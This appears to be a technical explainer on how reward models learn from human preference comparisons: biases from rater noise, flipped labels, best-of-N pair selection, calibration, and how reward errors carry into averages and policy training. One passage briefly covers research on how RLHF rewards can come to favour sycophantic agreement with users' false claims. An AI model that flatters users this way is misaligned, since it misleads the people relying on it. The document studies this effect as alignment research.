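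Near-copies of an answer can have the same effect. One paraphrase of answer 3, sampled as often as the original, would raise the answer's total share from 2% to about 4%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes requiring that adding a near-copy of an existing answer not significantly change the learned reward. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), standard Bradley–Terry learning fails this requirement. The problem is likely to be common with language models, which can give the same answer with different wording, order or length.

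The noise in raters' choices also affects the fitted ranking. When all three answers are equally common, the fit ranks answer 1 above answer 2. Shirali and colleagues show that doubling the noise reverses this order, so that it matches the order by mean reward. When choices are noisier, raters stay on the straighter part of σ, so strong preferences lose less of their influence.

In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The mean reward is highest for long and short summaries, but the fitted reward model ranks medium ones first. The researchers found a similar pattern in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. Borda count put a lukewarm answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group, while the mean reward put "not at all likely"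 first. Changing only the mix of alternatives changed Borda's winner. The survey was not about chatbots, and the researchers had to estimate each group's rewards from its answers, but it shows that ordinary disagreements can produce the effect.

#### Whether the mean is the right target

Shirali and colleagues defend the mean by asking which ways of combining the groups' rewards give a definite answer. Comparisons can't be used to detect a constant added to all of one group's rewards. Such a constant can change which group is worst off, so maximising the worst-off group's reward has no definite answer. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and the mean is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

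However, taking the mean requires an assumption about units. In the two-answer example, a rater who favours B by 4 units is one who chooses B 98% of the time. They may care a great deal about B, or they may have a mild preference and read carefully. The mean treats their consistency as strength of feeling in either case. Shirali and colleagues and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* both assume that every rater has the same level of noise.

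A developer who counts each choice as one vote could reasonably accept A's 51.7%. But it is much harder to defend a ranking of answers 1 and 2 that changes when raters see answer 3 slightly more often.

#### What anonymous choices leave out

If each rater makes one anonymous choice between A and B, the dataset contains only the rate of 51.7%. A population in which everyone favours A by 0.07 would produce the same rate, and in that population the mean reward favours A. No algorithm can use such data to tell the two populations apart. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a general version of this result by Gölz and colleagues, which holds for any number of users.

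Asking each rater to make the same comparison twice helps distinguish the two populations, because 37% of people in the mixed population would pick A both times, compared with 27% in the uniform one. Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats per rater a ranking by mean reward needs when the smallest difference between two means is Δ. A simple method estimates each rater's gap, clips it to the permitted range and averages the results. This can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because clipping can bias the estimates by an amount of order 1/√d when each rater makes d comparisons. Their better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and they prove that no method can improve on this in general.

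One of these methods replaces the usual estimate, log(W/(d − W)) for a rater who picks A in W of d comparisons, with H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The new estimate is always finite, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. The proof assumes that repeated choices are independent, which may not hold for people who remember their first answer. Repeats are also scarce. A large public dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

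A rater's response time provides evidence of how strong their preference is, which a single choice cannot. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it passes a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. If response times are ignored, this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Comparing the best of N answers with the worst

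Developers who build preference data from several answers to one prompt also choose which pairs to include. A common method is to draw N answers from a base model, mark the best as chosen, and mark either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what a reward model learns from such pairs if the judge always identifies the best and worst answers correctly.

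They start with a simpler version in which the best and worst answers come from two separate sets of N. The chosen and rejected answers are then independent, so the learned reward is log(P_best/P_worst), up to a prompt-only shift. P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N, and P_worst(y) the probability that it is the worst. If F is the share of the base model's answers that are no better than y, and each single answer is rare, this is approximately

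(N − 1)·log(F / (1 − F)).

If the rejected answer is instead an independent draw from the base model, the reward is log(P_best/P_base), which is approximately (N − 1)·log F plus a constant.

Both formulas rank answers correctly, but they use only an answer's rank among the base model's answers, not the size of its true reward. With N = 2, the first formula scores an answer at the 90th percentile 2.2 units higher than one at the median, however large or small the true difference is. The learned gap grows to 6.6 units with N = 4 and 33 with N = 16. It also widens if the base model changes so that more of its answers fall between the two, even though neither answer has changed.

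Increasing N from 4 to 16 multiplies the learned gaps by five, which affects a policy trained on the scores as much as dividing β by five would.

In practice, the best and worst answers come from the same set, so the worst never beats the best. The better answer in every pair wins 100% of the time, which makes its log-odds of winning infinite. Within its own limits, the reward model can always reduce its loss by widening the gaps in reward, which Pukdee and colleagues describe as maximising margins between better and worse answers. As with raters who never err, the data determine the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

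For reward models with bounded scores, the practical methods approach the simpler versions as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected answer is random, and exponentially when it is the worst. Real judges make mistakes, which would keep the log-odds finite, but the gaps would then also depend on how often the judges err.

### Inputs that the reward model measures badly

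A rater may respond to something that the reward model sees only through an unreliable measurement. Suppose half of all answers contain a factual error, and raters value a correct answer 1 unit more than a faulty one. The reward model sees only a flag for errors, and the flag is wrong 20% of the time. When one answer has a flag and the other does not, the flags match the truth in 64% of cases, reverse it in 4%, and hide the fact that the answers are equally good in 32%. Raters then choose the unflagged answer with probability

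0.64 × 0.731 + 0.04 × 0.269 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.639,

and the fitted gap is 0.57. With unlimited comparisons, the model would still undervalue correctness by 0.43 units. In the error decomposition this is modelling error, since the choices follow the true reward exactly.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study this problem in interactions that last several steps. Part of the situation, such as a user's goals, is hidden, so the learner uses an imperfect model to estimate it from what it can observe. It then fits a reward to features computed from these estimates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the error in the reward's parameters by three terms:

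√d/(ρ√n) + (T·B/√ζ)·ε + R·√ζ.

d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, T the number of steps, and ε the average error in the estimates of the hidden situation. B and R limit the size of the features and parameters, ρ measures how informative choices are at the extremes of the reward, and ζ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons reduce only the first term. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the other two terms shrink like √ε. Beyond roughly 1/ε comparisons, up to constants, a better estimate of the hidden situation reduces the bound more than additional comparisons.

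The example of the unreliable flag shows that the actual error can stop falling, but an upper bound alone does not prove that it does. To test their result, Zolnouri and Cayci simulated between 10 and 50,000 comparisons with ε set between 0.05 and 0.30. Choices followed the correct features, while the learner saw distorted ones. Over 100 trials per setting, the median error fell as comparisons increased and was generally larger for larger ε. The simulation supports the theory only loosely, because they set the distortion by hand instead of estimating a hidden situation, and because the curves for different values of ε sometimes crossed when they measured error as ordinary distance between parameters.

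### How estimation error falls with more comparisons

For a single pair with n votes, the fitted gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which raters choose the first answer. If the true gap is 1 unit, the standard error is 0.23 with 100 votes and 0.11 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the same rate holds for a broad class of reward models. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the parameters is at most of order

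C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C depends on the data and the true parameters. For non-linear rewards, an earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues included a term that remained however large n became. The newer result shows that this term came from the method of proof, at least when the reward model can represent the true reward and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

C depends on how much the compared answers differ. If the two answers in every pair have the same length, the comparisons contain no information about the value of length, however many there are. Chen and colleagues express this dependence with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the reward gap in each pair responds to each parameter. If the eigenvalue is zero, some combination of parameters has no effect on any comparison, and the theorem does not apply.

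Large reward models trained in full do not meet this condition. The matrix has as many rows as the model has parameters, and each comparison raises its rank by at most one, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. The InstructGPT reward model, for example, had thousands of times as many parameters as training pairs. The bound can apply when only a final layer of a few thousand weights is trained, but for large models trained in full, the rate is at best a rough guide.

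### Reward margins and connected comparisons

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the answers. The fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. With 100 votes, the model almost never reverses a true gap of 1 unit, but it reverses a gap of 0.1 about three times in ten. Pukdee and colleagues call the gap the margin and identify it as one of two quantities that control how many comparisons a reward model needs.

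The second quantity is connectivity. If raters compare ten short answers only with one another, and ten long answers only with one another, the fit can learn every reward gap within each group perfectly, but the comparisons don't determine the gap between the groups. A few comparisons between short and long answers would link the groups, but every estimated gap across them would then depend on those few comparisons.

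More generally, the connectivity, λ, compares how much two reward functions that the model could learn disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the answers on which the developer will test the model. The first quantity is the average squared difference between the functions' reward gaps on the pairs that raters compare. The second is the variance of the difference between the functions' rewards over the test answers. λ is the smallest ratio of the first to the second for any two such functions. It is low if two functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test answers. For a plain list of items, λ corresponds to a standard measure of how well connected the network of comparisons is.

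The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·K/(k²·λ),

where D is a constant and K measures the complexity of the model and falls as comparisons increase. Larger margins raise the first term, and better connectivity reduces the second.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items with a known reward. Spacing the scores evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, especially with little data. When they drew rejected answers almost entirely from the best or the worst items, both connectivity and accuracy dropped. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because λ describes the worst case and the actual reward may be easier to learn.

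They also trained four versions of a simple reward model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

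HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so many of their comparisons provide little information about the test pairs. SHP gave better accuracy despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. However, four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. The correct answers also came from another reward model, not from people.

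Best-of-N data creates a tradeoff between margins and connectivity. In the simpler version with independent answers, margins grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially. When N is large, nearly all comparisons between best and worst involve the same few answers at the extremes, so the data contain little information about the answers in between. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful.

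On artificial data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with at least 8,192 comparisons, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by as much as 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, the benefit of a large N shrank as data increased, but N = 2 never overtook larger values. There, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, which needed four times as many labels but half as many generated answers.

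Developers can also change the mix of answers they draw from. The learned gap between two answers grows with the share of base answers that fall between them, so a useful mix has many answers in the range where the reward model must tell answers apart. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model has to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring answers substantially reduced it.

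## What it takes for a learned reward to be unbiased

More comparisons and better-chosen pairs bring the fitted scores closer to the reward that the fit converges to, but the scores may still be wrong on average. "Unbiased" can mean three things here, and a reward or a training method can be unbiased in one sense but not the others.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

The learned reward is unbiased, in the sense used from here on, if its error, averaged over many refits, satisfies

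E[e | x, y] = c(x).

Apart from the prompt-only shift c(x), which the examples below set to zero, every response's average error must be zero.

Calibration starts from the score instead of the response. A learned reward is calibrated if

E[r* | r̂ = s] = s,

so that responses with a score of 3 have an average true reward of 3.

An example with normal distributions shows that these two properties differ. Suppose the true rewards of responses have mean 0 and variance 1, and r̂ adds an independent error that also has mean 0 and variance 1. A response with a true reward of 2 then scores 2 on average, so r̂ is unbiased. Now look only at responses that scored 2. The probability that such a response has true reward t is proportional to

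exp(−t²/2)·exp(−(2 − t)²/2),

which is symmetric around t = 1, so their average true reward is 1. True rewards of 2 are rare, and most responses that score 2 are more ordinary ones with a lucky error. Halving every score makes the reward calibrated, but a response with a true reward of 2 then scores 1 on average, so the halved reward is biased.

No adjustment can give both properties unless the error is zero. If r̂ is unbiased, E[r̂·r*] = E[r*²]. If it is calibrated, E[r̂·r*] = E[r̂²]. Together these give

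E[(r̂ − r*)²] = E[r̂²] − 2E[r̂·r*] + E[r*²] = 0.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction when they measure people's exposure to a hazard. As *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* explains, classical error means that measurements of a given true exposure average to that exposure. With Berkson error, the true exposures behind a given measurement average to that measurement. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives examples from radon research, where individual readings had classical error, and assigning the area's average to people without a reading introduced Berkson error.

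An unbiased reward has classical error, and a calibrated one has Berkson error. A reward model that does not distinguish between two kinds of response, and gives both their average true reward, also has Berkson error. In a simple linear regression, classical error in the explanatory variable shrinks the slope, multiplying it by the reliability ratio (the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones). In the example above, this ratio is 1/2, the same factor that calibrated the scores. Pure Berkson error does not bias the slope.

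That factor depends on which responses the developer scores. If their true rewards had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the factor would be 0.8, and responses that scored 2 would have an average true reward of 1.6. A reward calibrated on the reference policy's responses may therefore be miscalibrated on the trained policy's. This matters most for responses selected for their high scores, which a later section covers.

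The third meaning concerns the training loss. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) considers a model that predicts what share of people prefer one response to another. The model learns from the votes of n raters per pair, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted share q and the observed share. If the true share is p, the loss averages

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

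The second term comes from the randomness of the votes. With p = 0.7 and three raters, it is 0.07, so even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.07. The gradient is still right on average, because this term does not change with q.

The learned reward can be biased even when the gradient is unbiased, for two reasons. First, the target p is the share of raters who prefer a response, and they may be wrong about which response is better. Second, the reward gap is a nonlinear function of p, so an estimate of p that is right on average can still give a gap that is wrong on average.

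### What an unbiased reward requires

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from an account of how raters choose. Each rater adds a personal bias b to the true reward r* of each response, then picks the response with the higher total. Biases vary between raters, so a randomly drawn rater's choice is random. If the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero, such a rater chooses y over y′ with probability σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)).

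For the learned reward to be unbiased, the raters' biases must be centred on zero, their differences must follow a logistic distribution, and their spread must be known. The pairs in the dataset must also be chosen without regard to the rewards or the raters' biases.

Suppose raters tend to like a friendly tone, so that b averages m(y) instead of zero. The probability of choosing y becomes σ(r*(x, y) + m(y) − r*(x, y′) − m(y′)), and the fit converges to r* + m. For the learned reward to be unbiased, the judgement error m must be the same for every response to a prompt. An average of zero over the whole dataset is not enough. If raters overvalue friendly answers by one unit and undervalue terse ones by one unit, the errors may cancel overall, but every reward gap between a friendly answer and a terse one is wrong by two units. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* studies such a bias on prompts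 where the user takes a false position. It shows that if raters' choices follow the formula used to fit the reward, a single statistic of their choices between agreeing and correcting answers determines whether the learned reward favours agreement.

The size of the resulting error depends on how lopsided the choice already was. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a shared bias that moves the choice rate from 50% to 53%, which moves the fitted gap from 0 to 0.12. A shift of the same size, from 95% to 98%, would widen the gap by 0.95.

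The choice formula can also have the wrong shape. If differences in raters' biases follow a standard normal distribution, choices follow the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Fitting Bradley–Terry, the logistic version, to such choices turns a true gap of 1 into 1.67, a gap of 2 into 3.76 and a gap of 3 into 6.61. Rescaling the rewards cannot correct this, because the stretch grows with the gap, from 1.7 times to 2.2 times. Sun and colleagues say that the logistic version is usually used because it is convenient and fits somewhat better in practice.

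The spread of the biases is the noise that sets the unit of reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) expresses it as a temperature T that divides every reward gap. If raters choose correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, they do so 75% of the time at T = 2. A developer who assumes T = 1 when it is 2 will learn r*/2, which has an error of −r*/2, and cannot detect the mistake from the comparisons.

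One response is to stop trying to recover the reward's unit. *UBP2* (2026) treats the true reward as a hidden quantity that generates the choices, and aims only to find some reward in the class that would produce the same choices. This works if T is the same everywhere. If raters read answers about medicine twice as carefully as they read poems, the fitted gaps for medicine will be twice as large for the same true difference, and the developer cannot put medicine and poems on one scale without measuring care separately.

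The last requirement is about how pairs enter the dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the rewards. Filtering can easily violate this assumption. Suppose two raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. For a true gap of 1, both raters pick the better answer 53.4% of the time and the worse one 7.2%. The better answer therefore wins 88% of the remaining pairs, so the fitted gap is 2 instead of 1. Requiring three raters to agree would give a fitted gap of 3.

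Filtering preference data with an earlier reward model can also pass on that model's errors. Suppose the earlier model wrongly prefers answer B, and the developer discards half the picks for A as suspected mistakes. This halves A's odds, so a true reward gap of 1 in A's favour becomes 0.31.

### Why comparisons cannot reveal judgement error

The choices depend on r* and m only through their sum. In the jumper example, a true gap of 1.0 and a bias of 0.80 against A gave a gap of 0.20 in the raters' choices. A true gap of 0.20 judged without bias would give the same result, and so would a true gap of −1.0 with a bias of 1.20 in A's favour. All three predict the same choices on every comparison, including those the developer has not yet collected, so the developer can't distinguish them by collecting more votes, measuring held-out accuracy or checking agreement between raters. The loop test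 described earlier can reveal a wrong choice formula, but not a bias of this kind.

In the simulations in *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased teacher uses the same weights plus an error in a random direction. The teacher's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for its own weights, so the choices alone don't reveal the bias, however large the error. Detecting it requires comparing them with labels from the true reward.

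Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, study a related problem in which some labels are reversed. They give each comparison a weight w, the probability that its label was not reversed. Negating the reward and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so only the assumption that most labels are reliable rules out the negated reward. Even a developer who knew the true reward often couldn't tell whether a single label had been reversed. For a reward gap of 2, if the label was equally likely beforehand to be reversed or not, their formula implies that the best possible test is wrong 12% of the time.

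Testing for judgement error therefore requires evidence from outside the comparisons. Developers can run a program instead of asking people whether it looks right. They can ask people to rate advice again once they know how it turned out, as Liang and colleagues did. They can also have specialists spend longer on a sample of answers, although specialists make judgement errors too.

A controlled edit can measure both the size and direction of a bias. Suppose the developers' standard gives no credit for a friendly tone. They make an answer friendlier without changing its content and ask raters to compare the two versions. The true reward gap between the versions is zero, so raters should split evenly. If 60% prefer the friendlier version, the bias is log(60/40), or 0.41 units. With 400 independent raters, the margin of error is about 0.2 units.

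Such tests can show that a bias exists, but not that a reward is unbiased, because the requirement applies to every response and any test covers only some of them. An audit of randomly chosen responses may even find an average error near zero because biases in opposite directions cancel out.

### Random label flips shrink the gaps

Suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but each label has a 10% chance of being reversed, whichever response the rater picked. These reversals shrink the fitted reward gap because more labels favour the better response to begin with. At a true gap of 2, 881 of 1,000 raters pick the better response and 119 pick the worse one. Reversing 10% of each group moves 88 labels away from the better response and only 12 towards it, which leaves it with 805. The fitted gap is then log(805/195), or 1.42.

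In general, with a flip rate of ε, the better answer wins with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)).

This cannot exceed 1 − ε. So with 10% flips, and enough votes to fit each pair on its own, the fitted gap is always below log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

| True gap | Fitted gap with 10% flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 2.19 |

Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, and large ones become nearly indistinguishable from each other. Raising the temperature, by contrast, shrinks every gap by the same factor. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. At those two rates, the fitted gap cannot exceed 2.94 and 1.39, respectively.

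The shrunken gaps no longer add up. If A is 2 units better than B, and B is 2 units better than C, the votes imply gaps of 1.42 between A and B, 1.42 between B and C, and 2.05 instead of 2.83 between A and C, so no set of scores matches all three. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are about 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, all far below the true gaps of 2, 2 and 4. A fitted gap can therefore exceed 2.20 when the fit also draws on other comparisons.

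Collecting more data does not help because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the share of wrong labels stays the same. If the developers know the flip rate, they can make the loss unbiased in the third sense by using a corrected loss that averages to the loss on unflipped labels (see the section on correction methods).

### Finite data add a bias of their own

Even if every requirement holds, a finite number of comparisons cannot give an unbiased gap. Suppose n raters compare the same two answers, and each picks the better one with probability p. Any method of estimating the gap assigns some value t_j to the outcome in which j raters pick the better answer. The average estimate is

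Σ t_j·C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of n. This is a polynomial in p of degree n at most, whatever the values t_j. The true gap, log(p/(1 − p)), is not a polynomial, so no method gets it right on average for every p. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring the calibration of classifiers, proves that polynomials are the only functions of p with an unbiased estimate from n such choices, a result it traces to Paul Halmos in 1946.

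A rough argument is that n votes have only finitely many outcomes, so a method that always gives a finite estimate has a largest possible estimate. Its average estimate cannot exceed that value, so it must underestimate any larger true gap on average. Knowing in advance that the gap is at most 5, for example, would not remove the bias, because the log-odds is not a polynomial on any interval.

The observed share of votes is an unbiased estimate of p. *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) notes that converting that share into odds or log-odds makes it biased. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) points out that the plain estimate of the odds has an infinite average. A unanimous vote gives infinite odds, and it can happen for any p above zero.

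That chance can be large when there are few votes. With five comparisons at a true gap of 2, all five raters pick the better answer 53% of the time, and the plain estimate of the gap is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, which turns a 5–0 result into log(5.5/0.5), or 2.40, the largest estimate five votes can then produce.

| True gap | Chance that five raters unanimously pick the better answer | Average estimate with half a vote added to each side |
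|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 53% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 91% | 2.28 |

The bias is negligible for a gap of 1 but severe for a gap of 4. By the same argument, even the harmonic-number estimate that Aiyer and Shao use cannot be exactly unbiased for every p.

There is a way round the theorem if the number of votes isn't fixed in advance. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, collects votes until r of them favour the first answer, which takes N₁ votes. He then starts again and collects votes until r favour the second, which takes N₂. With H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, the estimate

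H_(N₂−1) − H_(N₁−1)

is exactly unbiased. It takes r/(p(1 − p)) votes on average. With r = 2, the smallest value Mendo allows, that is 19 votes for a gap of 2 and 113 for a gap of 4. Preference datasets come nowhere near this.

When each pair gets only one vote, as is usual, its plain estimate is always infinite, either positive or negative. Reward models give finite scores because they pool similar pairs and because developers limit how far training can push the scores. The size and direction of the remaining bias depend on those choices, and the single-pair calculation gives only a rough idea of it.

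For a single pair with many votes, this bias matters much less than the others. The plain estimate is too large by roughly (2p − 1)/(2n·p(1 − p)), leaving aside the tiny chance of a unanimous vote. With 100 votes at a gap of 2, that is 0.04 units, compared with a standard error of 0.31. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, so the bias matters less as votes accumulate. If 10% of the votes were flipped, the estimate of the same gap would be 0.58 units too small, however many votes there were.

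### Whether only the order matters

A developer could concede all these biases and still argue that reward gaps don't have to be right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to pick out good ones. They call this property order consistency, and it holds if r̂ = h(r*) for some strictly increasing function h, which may stretch or compress the scale in any way.

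Their assumption about raters is much weaker than Bradley–Terry. Raters must choose correctly at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. Under this assumption, the better answer still gets a majority of votes on every pair with a true gap above zero, even if raters follow Thurstone's model, the temperature is wrong, or votes are randomly flipped with probability below 50%.

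Aouad and colleagues give some support to the reply. In one of their constructions, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula compare every pair in a set of responses once, and each response's score is the share of its comparisons it wins. This score is a badly biased estimate of r* because it always lies between 0 and 1. Yet as the set grows, the expected difference in true reward between the highest-scoring response and the best one approaches zero.

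However, the argument holds only if raters favour the better answer on every pair, and shared biases break this condition. If A is better but B's friendly tone wins it 55% of the votes, an order-consistent reward learned from those votes ranks B first. The condition therefore relaxes the requirements on the shape and spread of raters' biases but keeps a version of the requirement on judgement error, the one requirement that comparisons cannot test.

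Even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair they compare, the learned reward can misorder answers that were compared only indirectly. Suppose A is 4 units better than W, B is 1.9 units better than M, and M is 1.9 units better than W, so A is 0.2 units better than B. Raters compare only A with W, B with M, and M with W. If 10% of votes are flipped, A's fitted lead over W is 2.05, while B's is 1.36 + 1.36 = 2.72, because flips shrink one large gap more than two smaller ones. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even with unlimited votes.

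For finite noise, Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the learned order is correct, but its conditions are demanding. The bound depends on a parameter ε, which must be below 0.15. With ε = 0.05, raters must choose correctly at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the model must agree with more than 95% of their labels. The bound then guarantees the correct order on somewhat less than 80% of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the theorem is of little use for such data.

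The experiments are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with a simpler method that predicts from a response alone whether it won its comparison. They trained reward models in more than 12,000 set-ups, using six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters, and 5% to 38% of its labels were wrong. The simpler method generally did better, although Bradley–Terry was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

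These experiments cannot show whether magnitudes matter, because Sun and colleagues judged every reward model by best-of-N with N = 500, which uses only the order of the scores. They chose this method because it is stable, efficient and effective. The simulated raters were also more likely to choose correctly when the gap between the two responses was larger, so no shared bias could reverse the order.

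Sun and colleagues' definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts, so it rules out reward shifts that depend only on the prompt and change how those responses rank. They also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which substantially improved the reward models. The gain was largest when two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. A reward model can easily label pairs from different prompts, but the experiments don't show whether people could sensibly compare an answer about laundry with one about tax.

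A learned reward can rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly by their average reward. Suppose developers score answers by their lead over one baseline answer, and raters compare each answer only with that baseline. Policy P always gives an answer 1.5 units better than the baseline. Policy Q gives the baseline answer half the time and one that is 4 units better the other half, so its average lead is 2. If 10% of the raters' labels are flipped, the scores still put the answers in the right order, but P's average score is 1.12 and Q's is 1.02, so P wrongly ranks above Q.

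Training with a KL penalty also depends on the magnitudes of the rewards, not just their order, because it weights each response by exp(r̂/β). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses this weighting using the difference between a proxy reward and the true one. If β = 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give two answers whose true rewards differ by 4, training on the true reward gives the worse answer a probability of 1.8%. Flipping 10% of the preference labels compresses the learned rewards, and training on those gives it a probability of 11.4%. Lowering β to 0.51 would correct this pair, but it would also turn a true gap of 1 into an effective gap of 1.5, so the policy would favour the better answer too strongly when the difference is small.

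## How reward error enters averages, value estimates and gradients

Developers usually average reward scores before acting on them. They average over many prompts to compare two versions of a model, and over sampled responses to compute policy updates during training. An error that disappears from one of these averages can remain or grow in another.

### Averages over a topic, a length or a policy

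Let s stand for whatever an estimate conditions on, such as the topic of the prompt, the length of the response or the policy that wrote it. Since r̂ = r* + e,

E[r̂ | s] = E[r* | s] + E[e | s].

A regression of proxy scores on s estimates the left side. With enough data, it recovers the right conditional mean exactly when the error averages to zero for every value of s. (Conditioning on the proxy score itself raises a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

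An average reward error of zero over all prompts is not enough. Suppose developers compare a new version of a model with the old one on the same prompts, half about laundry and half about tax. Any reward error that depends only on the prompt cancels in this comparison.

| Topic | True gain | Error in the gain | Gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Tax | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
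| Average | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The proxy gives the right average gain across all prompts, but developers who use the new version only where it seems to help most will use it for tax prompts, where it makes answers worse. The proxy's average also becomes wrong if the mix of prompts changes. If tax grows to 80% of prompts, the true gain falls to −0.04 while the proxy gain rises to +0.26.

The same thing happens when s is a number, such as length. In a linear regression of proxy scores on s, the slope is off by Cov(e, s)/Var(s). If raters overvalue every extra hundred words by 0.1 units, the slope is too high by 0.1 units per hundred words, no matter how many responses the developers score.

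When s is the version of the model, a small difference in how accurately a judge grades the two versions can outweigh a real improvement. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses a language model that judges whether outputs pass or fail. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the true difference between them. In one of his examples, the judge recognises good outputs from the new version 3 percentage points less often, and a true gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. This happens because the drop in recognition applies to all the good outputs from the new version, while the improvement adds only two good outputs per hundred. Testing on more tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

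### Errors that repeat and errors that change

A language model acting as a judge can give the same response a different score each time. Its score on call k is r* + b + η_k, where b is an error that repeats on every call and η_k is independent noise. Averaging over calls reduces the noise but not b. If b has a standard deviation of 0.5 across responses and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square error is 1.12 for one call, 0.59 for the mean of 10 calls and 0.51 for the mean of 100.

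A fitted reward model normally has no such noise. It gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores does not reduce its error. This is true even of an unbiased reward model, because "unbiased" means that the errors average to zero over many refits, and developers train against only one fit. The error of that fit on each response stays the same throughout training.

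Averaging over different responses can still cancel unrelated errors. But errors on similar responses are usually related, because a reward model pools evidence from them. If a fitted model happens to overrate numbered steps, it overrates them in nearly every answer. The rewards for a policy that always writes numbered steps then contain the same error each time, and averaging does not cancel it.

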